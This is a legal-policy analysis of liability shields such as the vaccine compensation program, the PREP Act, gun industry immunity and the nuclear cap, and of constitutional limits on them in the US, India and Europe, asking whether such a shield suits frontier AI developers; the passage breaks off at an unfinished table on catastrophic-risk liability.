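The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation program, and people must generally file a claim there before they can sue a manufacturer. The claim is against the government, and a special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides it. A table lists known side effects of each vaccine and how soon they appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it proves that something else caused the injury. For other injuries, the claimant must prove that the vaccine was the cause. In either case, she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

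A tax of $0.75 on each dose funds the awards, which cover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is also $250,000, a sum Congress set in 1986 and has never raised. Had it kept up with inflation, it would be more than $700,000 today. The program can pay a claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable and made in good faith.

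A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, as the parents of Hannah Bruesewitz did. Hannah began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was a baby. The program rejected the family's claim but awarded $126,800 for legal fees and costs. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars all design claims over vaccine side effects. Suits over faulty manufacturing and some suits over inadequate warnings can still proceed. The Act protects manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that a different design could always avoid a particular side effect, so the word "unavoidable"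 would have no effect on their reading. He also described the Act as a bargain in which manufacturers fund compensation from their sales in exchange for avoiding costly lawsuits.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept improving their designs. Scalia gives her some support in his opinion, where he notes that federal regulators had never specified in their rules how they judge whether a vaccine is safe and effective. But a purified vaccine with fewer side effects replaced DTP in the United States during the 1990s, while the shield was in force, so lawsuits are evidently not the only way to get a safer design.

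By August 2026 the program had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run it. More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after special masters had rejected test cases that blamed vaccines for autism. Claimants have done much better recently, and Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted awards in about 85% of the claims decided between June 2024 and November 2025. In total, claimants have received about $5 billion and their lawyers another $650 million.

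The program is slower than Congress intended. The Act gives a special master 240 days to decide most claims, but a decision takes two to three years on average. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), annual claims rose 62% in ten years while the law still allowed only eight special masters. The health secretary can also remove injuries from the program's injury table without a vote in Congress. A January 2021 rule did so for shoulder injuries, though the department later rescinded it. Victims could therefore lose part of what the Act gave them in exchange for the manufacturers' liability shield, even though the shield stayed in place.

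### Emergency products under the PREP Act

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines cannot use this program. Those vaccines come under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which lets the health secretary grant immunity for medical products used in an emergency. The immunity protects manufacturers, distributors, health workers and governments against almost every kind of claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022).

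The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, so a company could be reckless and still keep this immunity. A claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and can sue only in the federal court in Washington, D.C. If federal drug law regulates the conduct, a claim against a manufacturer fails unless the government has already penalized the manufacturer for that conduct.

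Victims can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It covers medical expenses, lost income and death benefits, but not pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. Applicants have only one year to file, and no court can review the program's decisions.

By June 2026 the program had decided 7,407 COVID-19 claims and paid 60 of them, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found another 45 eligible but had not yet determined their payments. About three-quarters of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline, problems that a lawyer might have prevented. Another 6,745 claims were awaiting a decision. Some earlier awards were very small, including $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after a swine flu vaccine (HRSA, 2025).

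The program was also unprepared for the pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 related to COVID-19, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). An AI catastrophe could also produce thousands of claims at once, so a compensation program for AI would need staff and money in place beforehand.

### Guns

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, cities and shooting victims sued gun companies over how they marketed and distributed guns. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, as the law firm alert *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025) recounts. The Act bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers when the harm came from someone else's unlawful use of a gun. It also required judges to dismiss pending suits. A similar law for AI could end the current suits over the Florida State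 shooting.

The Act has several exceptions. Victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone he should have known was dangerous, or who was negligent because he broke a safety law. They can sue for breach of contract. They can also sue over a defective gun, but generally not if it went off because someone deliberately committed a crime with it. The most important exception applies when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm.

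This last exception has helped some victims. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the families of nine victims sued the rifle's maker, Remington. They argued that its marketing broke a Connecticut law against unfair trade practices, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. Mexico argued that this aided and abetted illegal sales, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. A federal appeals court let the case continue. The court imagined a manufacturer that stood at the border, watched cartel agents buy its guns, and then sent more guns to the same dealer.

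In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale the manufacturers had helped with, or named the dealers. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and failing to police independent dealers did not make the manufacturers accomplices. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Mexico had objected to practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit*).

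Under a shield like this, the hospital patient would probably lose. She could show that the developer knew criminals misused its models, but not that it had knowingly helped with this attack. The White House's March 2026 recommendation about misuse by third parties is closer to the gun law than to the nuclear or vaccine law, because victims would get no money in return.

The gun law didn't replace lawsuits with stronger regulation, either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees the safety of most household goods, has no power over guns. Victims whose cases don't fit an exception can usually sue only the shooter, who may well be dead or unable to pay.

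### The bargains compared

The table includes the PREP Act as a contrast with the main vaccine program.

| Law | What the industry gained | What victims received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | A cap, now about $16.3 billion per accident | Guaranteed funds, and easier proof after the worst accidents | Insurers paid $71 million over Three Mile Island; no accident has tested the pool |
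| Childhood vaccine act (1986) | Immunity from design claims, and limits on other suits | Awards without proof of fault, funded by a tax on doses | The program has compensated about half of all decided claims, and about 85% recently |
| PREP Act (2005) | Immunity except for willful misconduct | Limited benefits from public funds | The program has paid 60 of 7,407 decided COVID-19 claims |
| Gun industry immunity (2005) | Immunity from most suits over criminal misuse | No fund | Mexico lost; Sandy Hook families settled for $73 million under an exception |

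The nuclear and vaccine laws show that a shield can leave many victims better off than an uncertain lawsuit would. Someone with a listed vaccine injury doesn't have to prove negligence, and a family fleeing a reactor accident doesn't have to wait for a trial to be compensated. But a compensation program does little for victims if hardly anyone can collect from it, as happened under the PREP Act.

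### Would the nuclear bargain work for AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the most developed proposal to copy the nuclear system. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer.

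If the hospital attack met the definition, the patient wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The small company that sold the coding assistant would owe her nothing. Trout's bargain is far better for victims than SB 3444, which would have given developers immunity without setting up a fund.

Trout argues for a cap on liability because a company's assets already limit what victims can collect. A cap set well above those assets and backed by insurance could therefore give victims more than unlimited liability would. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He thinks raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less work rather than take more care. If that work is as dangerous as he fears, though, doing less of it might be good.

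Compulsory insurance would also help with developers that underestimate the danger, a problem that liability alone doesn't solve. Those that underestimate it most may move fastest, since they see the least reason to slow down. With compulsory insurance, they would have to pay premiums now against a distant and uncertain loss.

AI lacks the conditions that led Congress to shield vaccine makers. Two of the three DTP manufacturers had left the market, and children needed the vaccine. No frontier AI developer has left the market because of lawsuits. This weakens the case for a liability cap today, but not the case for compulsory insurance. Congress could require insurance first and consider a cap only if insurers refused to offer enough coverage without one.

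The small number of frontier developers is another problem for an AI pool. The nuclear pool is large because it has 95 reactors. If five AI developers each promised $158 million, the total would be $790 million, less than the $1 billion in damage that many bills treat as catastrophic. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The largest technology companies could probably pay that, but a smaller developer might not, especially if the disaster had also destroyed its business.

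Members of a small group might find it easier to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety lessons among their owners. According to Trout, it once got a utility's top executives fired by taking warnings the utility had ignored to the company's board and the NRC. But most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and antitrust law may restrict what they can agree on.

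Trout also expects insurers to act as regulators by inspecting developers, studying how disasters might happen and pressing for stricter rules. He points out that a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the nuclear liability policies. Insurers that share a risk don't have to worry that a competitor will win customers by demanding fewer precautions.

That is plausible, but private insurers carry only about 3% of the nuclear system's $16.3 billion. Reactor owners have promised to pay most of the rest after an accident. An insurer with $500 million at stake has good reason to inspect a developer, but it would lose the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. A government would probably have to cover losses beyond what insurers and developers could pay. Tran asks what would justify spending public money on private AI risks when AI, unlike vaccination, doesn't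 clearly provide a public good.

Licensing is a larger gap. A nuclear plant can't operate without a license from the NRC, and financial protection is a condition of getting one. Vaccine makers need federal approval for each product, and in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court relied on the regulators' role to explain why Congress might bar design-defect suits. No federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. If Congress shielded AI developers without requiring one, it would do what it did with guns and remove the pressure of lawsuits without putting a comparable regulator in charge.

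The hazard from AI is also harder to define. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Trout answers that the dangers of nuclear power were also very uncertain when the industry began. He is right about the probabilities, but even in 1957 engineers knew they were insuring against a release of radiation from a particular building. An AI disaster might be an engineered disease, a failure of the power grid or something nobody has thought of, and investigators might not be able to tell which model was involved.

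Both successful compensation programs depend on recognizing a covered injury. The vaccine program can list seizures or shoulder injuries in a table, with the hours or days within which they should appear. Nobody could yet write such a table for AI. Trout suggests defining a critical occurrence by factors such as the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon and whether critical infrastructure was hit. Developers and victims would fight over that definition, because it would decide whether a victim could use strict liability or had to prove negligence.

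## Do existing constitutions already limit liability shields?

The U.S. Constitution probably wouldn't stop Congress from shielding AI developers, though the Supreme Court has never settled whether victims must get something in return. Some state constitutions are much stricter, but they limit only shields created by state law. Courts in India and Europe have linked industrial dangers to a right to life, but legislatures there still have a good deal of freedom.

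### Trading a lawsuit for compensation

Federal constitutional challenges to liability shields rely mainly on due process. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A victim can argue that her right to sue is a form of property, or that a law abolishing it is too arbitrary to satisfy due process.

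The main early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central Railroad Company v. White* (1917). Jacob White, a night watchman who guarded tools for a new railroad station, died in an accident at work in 1914. New York had just replaced most lawsuits over accidents in dangerous jobs with fixed compensation. Under the new law, his widow didn't have to prove that the railroad was careless, but she couldn't sue it for full damages. The railroad objected to paying when it might have done nothing wrong.

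The Court upheld the law, holding that nobody has a "vested interest in any rule of law", so legislatures can rewrite the rules of negligence. It also considered the effect on workers, because ending their lawsuits was an essential part of the scheme. An injured worker could no longer win as much but was sure of moderate compensation, whoever was at fault.

The Court doubted that a state could abolish all such claims "without setting up something adequate in their stead", but declined to decide the point. It also warned that it might not accept payments that were too small. Duff writes in *White May Not Be Case to Cite for Workers' Compensation* that the Court has never returned to the question of how much is enough.

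### The nuclear cap in the Supreme Court

In 1973, two organizations and 40 people who lived near Duke Power's planned reactors in the Carolinas challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which then capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. A trial judge struck down the cap because he found that it had no rational relation to the damage an accident might do, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing in return for their lost claims.

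In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his decision. It called the cap "a classic example of an economic regulation", so the challengers had to show that Congress had acted irrationally. They failed because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and the companies had refused without a cap. Any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, and Congress had promised to consider further help if $560 million wasn't enough.

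The Court also rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, because the licensing rules remained as strict as before and an accident could still wreck the plant and bankrupt its owner.

The neighbors' remaining argument was that victims deserved a fair substitute for their right to sue. The Court wrote that it was "not at all clear" that due process required one, but found that the Act provided one because victims got an assured fund and didn't have to prove negligence. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether Congress could have taken away the right to sue without providing a substitute.

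Even the substitute that the Court approved could leave victims with very little. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) pointed out that after a major accident they might get 10 cents on the dollar or less. $560 million would cover 8 cents of each dollar of the $7 billion in property damage that the government estimated in 1957, before counting deaths and injuries.

A lawyer attacking an AI immunity could use some of the Court's reasoning in *Duke Power*. Frontier developers don't need a federal license, so no licensing process would keep them careful. While a reactor accident destroys the owner's plant, a developer whose model helps someone make a weapon may lose nothing physical. But these points are better evidence that an immunity would be unwise than that it would be irrational. Congress could say that it wanted to encourage American AI development, and under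 *Duke Power* that might well be enough to uphold the immunity.

A challenger might also have to wait for a disaster before suing. The neighbors could sue before any accident because the reactors would warm two lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and because the Court accepted that Duke Power probably wouldn't finish or run them without the cap. AI companies are already building frontier models without a shield, so someone who fears those models would struggle to prove that an immunity caused the danger.

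### What courts have allowed since

The Court had another chance to answer the question in 1985. A California jury had awarded $1,287,783 to a patient whose doctors failed to diagnose a heart attack. Under a state cap, the judge cut the portion for pain and other noneconomic losses from $500,000 to $250,000. In exchange, the patient got neither access to a compensation fund nor an easier way to prove the claim. California's highest court suggested that keeping malpractice insurance available was a sufficient benefit.

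In *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a patient's appeal against a cap on malpractice damages, finding no substantial federal question. Justice Byron White dissented, writing that *Duke Power* had left open whether due process requires a legislature to provide an adequate substitute when it limits the right to sue. Courts in Texas, New Hampshire, North Dakota and Ohio had struck down similar caps on federal grounds, while those in California and Indiana had upheld them. The dismissal technically counts as a ruling against the patient's federal claim, but lower courts read such unexplained rulings narrowly.

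The gun industry's immunity is a closer match for an AI shield than the nuclear cap is, since it offers victims no compensation fund. In 1999 a gunman shot several people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then killed a mail carrier, Joseph Ileto. Ileto's mother and some of the survivors sued the guns' makers and sellers, and Congress passed the immunity while their case was under way. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the law and applied it to most of the pending claims. The court reviewed the law as leniently as the Supreme Court had reviewed the nuclear cap, and noted that victims could still bring the kinds of claims the law exempts from the immunity.

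A law that gave AI developers immunity with a few exceptions would therefore probably survive in federal court. One that barred every claim, even for intentional harm, and set up no compensation fund would be easier to challenge, because courts would have to answer the question that the Supreme Court has avoided.

### The argument for a right to redress

Goldberg (2005) argues in *The Constitutional Status of Tort Law* that courts should read due process as giving victims a right to a body of law through which they can seek redress from those who wrong them, though not a right to any particular tort rule.

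Goldberg traces the idea to English writers such as John Locke and William Blackstone, and to an 1885 Supreme Court opinion that described providing for "the redress of private wrongs" as every state's duty. The Court already uses due process to protect defendants from excessive punitive damages. He reasons that if the Constitution limits what tort law can do to defendants, it should also guarantee victims some minimum of redress.

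Under Goldberg's test, a judge would start with the interest at stake and the kind of wrong. Bodily safety deserves more protection than an expected profit, and a victim of malice has a stronger claim than a victim of carelessness. The judge would then ask how badly the law interferes with the claim, since abolishing it is worse than limiting it. Finally, the judge would look at the legislature's reasons. Goldberg would defer to a law that weeds out false claims, but he would be suspicious of one that sacrifices victims with good claims for general prosperity.

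He applies the test to a Virginia cap on all malpractice damages. A patient with $10 million in lifetime medical costs would have recovered less than $2 million, and he thinks a court could reasonably strike down the cap. A $250,000 cap on pain and suffering alone would be more likely to survive, because most victims could still recover their financial losses. Even that cap might fail when applied to homemakers or elderly people, who may have few financial losses.

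SB 3444, the failed Illinois immunity bill, would do badly on this test because it would have abolished injury claims without offering compensation. The main point in its favor is its exception for recklessness. An immunity for purely financial losses would be more likely to pass. Goldberg suggests that courts should defer more to laws like the federal statute on the Y2K computer bug, which removed liability for economic loss carelessly caused by selling defective software.

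One objection is that judges have used due process this way before, with bad results. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court struck down many economic reforms, most famously a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In *Truax v. Corrigan* (1921), it struck down an Arizona law that stopped a restaurant owner from getting a court order against picketing workers. Goldberg agrees that *Truax* was wrong, because the owner's interest in future business was much weaker than an interest in bodily safety. The distinction is sensible, but his test would rely on judges to draw many more like it.

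Critics also say that the Constitution restrains the government but doesn't oblige it to provide anything. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a county had no constitutional duty to protect a boy from his father's beatings. Goldberg replies that he is asking for a body of law, not for protection from violence. He also points out that governments already have some duties to act, such as providing lawyers for people accused of crimes.

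Goldberg's argument also covers less AI liability than many supporters want. He concedes that it has no force if tort law is a tool for deterring dangerous conduct on the public's behalf, but deterrence is a main reason for wanting AI companies to face lawsuits. The right he argues for is also weaker for strict liability.

The Supreme Court hasn't adopted Goldberg's theory, but he also suggests a more modest use for it when it is unclear whether a federal law displaces state claims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about a worker contaminated with plutonium, the Court found it hard to believe that Congress would silently remove every remedy for people injured by illegal conduct. A judge who took that approach could read a vague AI statute as preserving tort claims, but not a statute that expressly barred them.

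### How states read the right to a remedy

State courts have been more willing to strike down shields. Goldberg cites a count of 82 decisions striking down limits on tort claims between 1983 and 2001, and 140 upholding them. When challengers won, they usually did so under state constitutions. Those wins are fairly secure, because federal courts can't review a state court's decision if it also rests on the state's constitution, as *Medical Malpractice Damage Caps* notes.

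About 40 state constitutions contain a right-to-remedy clause. Most descend from Magna Carta's promise that the king would not sell, deny or delay justice. Some judges read the clause as requiring only that courts stay open for whatever claims the law recognizes, which leaves the legislature free to abolish a claim. Others read it as limiting the legislature too.

| State | What the courts require | Example |
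|---|---|---|
| Florida | A reasonable alternative, or an overpowering public need that the state can't meet another way | In 1973, the court struck down a ban on suits over minor car damage |
| Kentucky | No abolition of claims that existed when the state adopted its 1891 constitution | In 1991, the court struck down a time limit on suits against builders |
| Oregon | A remedy that is substantial enough, given the legislature's reasons for limiting it | The court upheld a $3 million cap for a public hospital in 2016, but in 2020 rejected a $500,000 cap in a private suit by a man who had lost a leg |
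| Indiana | Very little, since the legislature can decide which injuries the law recognizes | In 2000, the court upheld a ten-year limit on product liability suits |

An immunity like SB 3444's, with no compensation fund, would be hard to defend in Florida and probably easy to defend in Indiana. California, where several of the leading developers are based, has no right-to-remedy clause. The lack of one matters less because people injured elsewhere can often sue under their own state's law.

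The Oregon court has also changed how it interprets the clause. In 2001 it held that the clause protected claims that existed when Oregon adopted its constitution in 1857. In 2016 it abandoned that rule, partly because it saw no reason to freeze the law at that date. A victim who relies on a court's interpretation of general words can't be sure it will last.

### Arizona's express ban

Arizona's constitution is much more specific. It forbids any law "limiting the amount of damages to be recovered" for causing death or injury. A separate clause provides that the right to sue for injuries "shall never be abrogated". Both provisions have been in the constitution since Arizona became a state in 1912. In 1986 and 1994, voters rejected proposals to weaken these protections.

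If the hospital patient's case arose in Arizona, the state constitution would bar the legislature from limiting her $6 million award to $1 million. A judge wouldn't have to find that the cap was unreasonable or that the legislature should have offered her something else. The ban applies regardless of how dangerous the defendant's business is, so it would cover an AI developer without a special rule for AI.

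But even in Arizona, the highest court held in 2023 that the clause against abolishing claims protects only those that existed at statehood or developed from them. The clause therefore didn't protect a negligence claim against a club that had served alcohol to a man who later drove drunk and killed two people. A developer could argue the same about the patient's suit. Negligence is an old claim, but liability for enabling someone else's crime is newer, and a court might decide that the legislature could abolish it.

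### Why Illinois judges struck down caps

Illinois has a remedy clause too, but its courts treat it mostly as a statement of principle. They have struck down damages caps under other parts of the constitution. According to McBride's history of the state's tort reforms, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a $500,000 limit on malpractice damages in 1976. The injured patient had argued that the limit discriminated against the people with the worst injuries.

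The Illinois Supreme Court extended this reasoning to other industries in *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997). Vernon Best was moving slabs of hot steel when part of his forklift collapsed and hydraulic fluid caught fire. He suffered burns over 40% of his body and broke both heels leaping from the cab. A 1995 law limited noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and disfigurement, to $500,000 in nearly all negligence and product liability suits over death, injury or property damage.

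The court struck down the cap partly because Illinois forbids "special legislation", meaning a law that favors a select group without a sound reason. The cap favored some defendants at the expense of the most badly injured people, whatever the facts of their cases. The legislature said it wanted to lower the cost of lawsuits, but the court objected that one class of victims would bear the whole burden.

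The court also found a violation of the separation of powers. When a jury awards far too much, an Illinois judge can offer the plaintiff a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial. The judge must base that decision on the evidence in each case. The legislature had taken over this judicial role by cutting every award above $500,000 to that amount.

The legislature tried again in 2005 with a cap that covered only malpractice. It limited noneconomic damages to $500,000 against doctors and $1 million against hospitals. The test case concerned Abigaile Lebron, who suffered severe brain damage around the time of her birth. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), four justices of the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the separation of powers. Two justices dissented in part.

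### Would SB 3444 have survived?

The separation of powers would have been a fairly weak ground for attacking SB 3444. The caps in *Best* and *Lebron* reduced awards that juries had already made, whereas SB 3444 would have prevented any award. The court also accepted in *Lebron* that the legislature can change the common law and limit remedies, in a passage quoted in Capitol Fax's *This just in supremes strike down IL med mal caps* (2010). A developer could argue that SB 3444's immunity did the same.

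Oddly, the legislature could then abolish a claim but not cap the damages. The victims could reply that SB 3444 was in effect a limit on large awards, because it would have removed liability only when the harm passed a threshold. That argument has some merit, but the bill still wouldn't have required a judge to change a verdict.

The ban on special legislation would have been a bigger threat to SB 3444. In *Best*, the court relied on an earlier decision that struck down a workers' compensation rule because it made full recovery depend on chance events. SB 3444's threshold of 100 victims would similarly have made each family's claim depend on how many other people were hurt.

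The bill also favored the largest companies, because only frontier developers could claim the immunity. A smaller company whose model enabled the same attack would have owed full damages.

Under the reasoning in *Best*, the court would probably have struck down the immunity in SB 3444. The state could have argued that only the largest models pose such dangers, and that their developers had to publish safety plans in return for immunity. This argument might have worked, because the court presumes that statutes are valid. But the court struck down the 1995 law even though it contained eight findings in support of its cap, and SB 3444, as the Illinois General Assembly printed it, contained none. The outcome is uncertain because none of the justices who decided *Lebron* is still on the court.

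### When voters amend a constitution to allow caps

An amendment can also strengthen a shield, as one did in Texas. In 1988 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a cap on malpractice damages for violating the state constitution's remedy clause. In 2003 the legislature passed a new cap, which limited noneconomic damages to $250,000 against doctors and at most $500,000 against hospitals and similar institutions. To keep the court from striking down the new cap, the legislature asked voters to approve a constitutional amendment, Proposition 12. Voters approved it that September, with about 51% in favor.

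Since 2005 the amendment has also let the legislature cap noneconomic damages in any kind of case outside medicine, by a three-fifths vote of each house. Texas could therefore cap what AI developers owe for pain and suffering despite the state's remedy clause. The amendment doesn't authorize caps on economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages.

Several other states held referendums on malpractice caps in 2004, according to *Are Medical Malpractice Damages Caps Constitutional* (Mello, 2015). New York's workers' compensation law, which the Supreme Court upheld in *White*, also depended on an amendment. After the state's highest court struck down an earlier version, a 1913 amendment allowed the legislature to replace lawsuits with fixed payments. Unlike Texas patients, New York's workers received guaranteed compensation in place of the claims they lost.

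A campaign for a state constitutional amendment on AI liability could end with a stronger shield instead of a ban on shields. AI companies could pay for advertising and propose their own amendments, and an amendment protecting them would be as hard to reverse as one protecting victims.

### Bhopal and absolute liability in India

On the night of December 2, 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Indian government's compensation process eventually recognized more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. India's parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York. A federal judge sent the dispute back to India.

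In February 1989, India's Supreme Court approved a $470 million settlement with Union Carbide, which ended the civil claims before any trial on whether the company was liable. The government had originally demanded more than $3 billion. About 570,000 people later received compensation, so an equal share of the settlement would have been roughly $825 each. In 1991 the Court upheld the settlement but revived the criminal cases and told the government to make up any shortfall. In 2023 it refused the government's request to make the company pay more.

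While the Bhopal case was pending, the Court announced a much stricter rule in another case. In December 1985, oleum gas leaked from a Delhi factory owned by the company Shriram. M. C. Mehta, a lawyer, had already petitioned the Court about the plant's dangers. He used Article 32 of India's constitution, which lets people go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce their fundamental rights, including the right to life in Article 21.

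In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), India's Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, however careful it was. This rule of absolute liability has none of the exceptions in the older English rule of strict liability, such as the one for accidents caused by a stranger. The Court added that a larger and richer company should pay more, so that the award would deter it.

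Under this rule, if a judge classified frontier AI as hazardous, the hospital patient wouldn't have to prove negligence, and the developer couldn't avoid liability by blaming the attacker. Such a rule could also have stopped Union Carbide from avoiding liability by saying that a disgruntled worker had sabotaged the plant.

But the Court didn't decide whether Article 21 binds a private company like Shriram, and it left the victims to seek compensation in ordinary lawsuits. In 1991, in the Bhopal case, the chief justice called the rule a non-binding remark. The Court rejected that view five years later, when it made chemical companies pay for polluting the soil and wells of a village in Rajasthan. Even so, absolute liability is most easily understood as a tort rule that judges announced in a constitutional case, and Parliament can generally change tort rules.

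### Did the rule stop Parliament?

In 2010 Parliament capped liability for nuclear accidents. The operator of a large power reactor would be liable without proof of fault, but only up to 15 billion rupees, then about $320 million. The government would cover losses above that, up to a total of about $450 million, slightly less than the 1989 Bhopal settlement. The law also excused operators from accidents caused by war, terrorism or exceptional natural disasters, although *Mehta* allowed no exceptions.

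Opponents asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law, relying on *Mehta* and the right to life. The Court agreed to consider their petition but never suspended the cap.

The 2010 law did let an operator that had paid victims recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident, a provision that recalled Bhopal. Foreign reactor makers objected to this for years, and few were willing to sell to India. In December 2025 Parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the accident deliberately.

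The new caps range from 1 billion rupees (about $11 million) for the smallest reactors to 30 billion (about $330 million) for the largest. So a private company could run a small reactor with less liability than the 2010 law imposed on large ones, and the supplier of a faulty part might owe nothing.

The rule in *Mehta* therefore didn't prevent Parliament from capping liability in 2010 or from protecting suppliers in 2025. The Supreme Court could still hold that Article 21 itself forbids such low caps, and Parliament couldn't reverse that ruling with an ordinary law. But the Court did not do so in the 15 years between the two statutes. The lesson for AI is that a constitutional judgment or amendment has to state clearly that it binds the legislature.

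### The duty to protect life in Europe

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires each state to protect the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has failed to do so.

The leading case on dangerous activities arose from an explosion at a garbage dump in Istanbul. Experts warned the authorities in 1991 that methane from the dump could explode, but nobody installed a system to vent it. In April 1993 the gas exploded, and a landslide of garbage buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties, but it fined them less than €10 each and suspended the fines. Another court awarded Öneryıldız a small sum, which the authorities didn't pay.

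In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Article 2. The court said that a state must have rules on the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private, and must inform people about the risks. When people die, the state must investigate properly, and serious official negligence may require criminal prosecution.

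A European government that ignored expert warnings about an AI system could therefore violate Article 2, even if a private company had built the system. The Convention's duty to regulate arises before anyone dies, so it is more useful than a right to sue against a danger that might leave no survivors.

However, the Strasbourg court doesn't hear cases against companies. The hospital patient would first have to sue the developer in a national court, and then complain to Strasbourg that the state hadn't protected her. If she won there, the state would owe her compensation, and the developer would owe nothing unless national law made it pay.

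Article 2 might still limit a liability shield indirectly. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that when medical negligence kills someone, a civil claim can satisfy the state's duty to provide a remedy. If a country abolished civil claims against AI developers and offered neither prosecutions nor compensation, it would be hard to identify any remaining remedy. A cap on liability combined with a compensation fund would be much easier to defend.

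Article 6 of the Convention protects access to a court. In *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014), the family of a man who had died from asbestos exposure challenged a ten-year limit on claims. The limit had expired before he could have known he was ill. The Strasbourg court found a violation, and Switzerland later lengthened the limit. But Article 6 mainly guarantees a hearing for rights that national law already recognizes, so it is less help to a victim whose claim the legislature has openly abolished.

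The effect of such a ruling also depends on the country. A British court that finds a statute incompatible with the Convention can only declare it so, and the statute remains in force until Parliament or the government changes it.

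## Does the risk of an existential catastrophe justify a special liability rule?

The risk of an existential catastrophe is a good reason to treat frontier AI differently from other products, but it supports controlling AI systems before release more strongly than changing who can sue afterward. A developer can't pay for a loss much larger than its own assets, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Under the most ambitious liability proposal, a developer that caused a smaller accident would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked, but current constitutional law would probably block awards as large as the proposal needs.

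### How liability weakens as the harm grows

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to the public is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If a statute caps its liability at $1 billion, that figure falls to $10 million.

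A company that cared only about money would pay no more to remove the risk than its expected liability. This company would turn down a $6 billion safety program worth $100 billion to everyone else. The table shows how the gap between what safety is worth to the company and what it is worth to everyone else grows as the harm gets larger and its probability stays at 1%.

| Size of the harm | Expected loss to the public | Developer's expected liability | The same with a $1 billion cap |
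|---|---|---|---|
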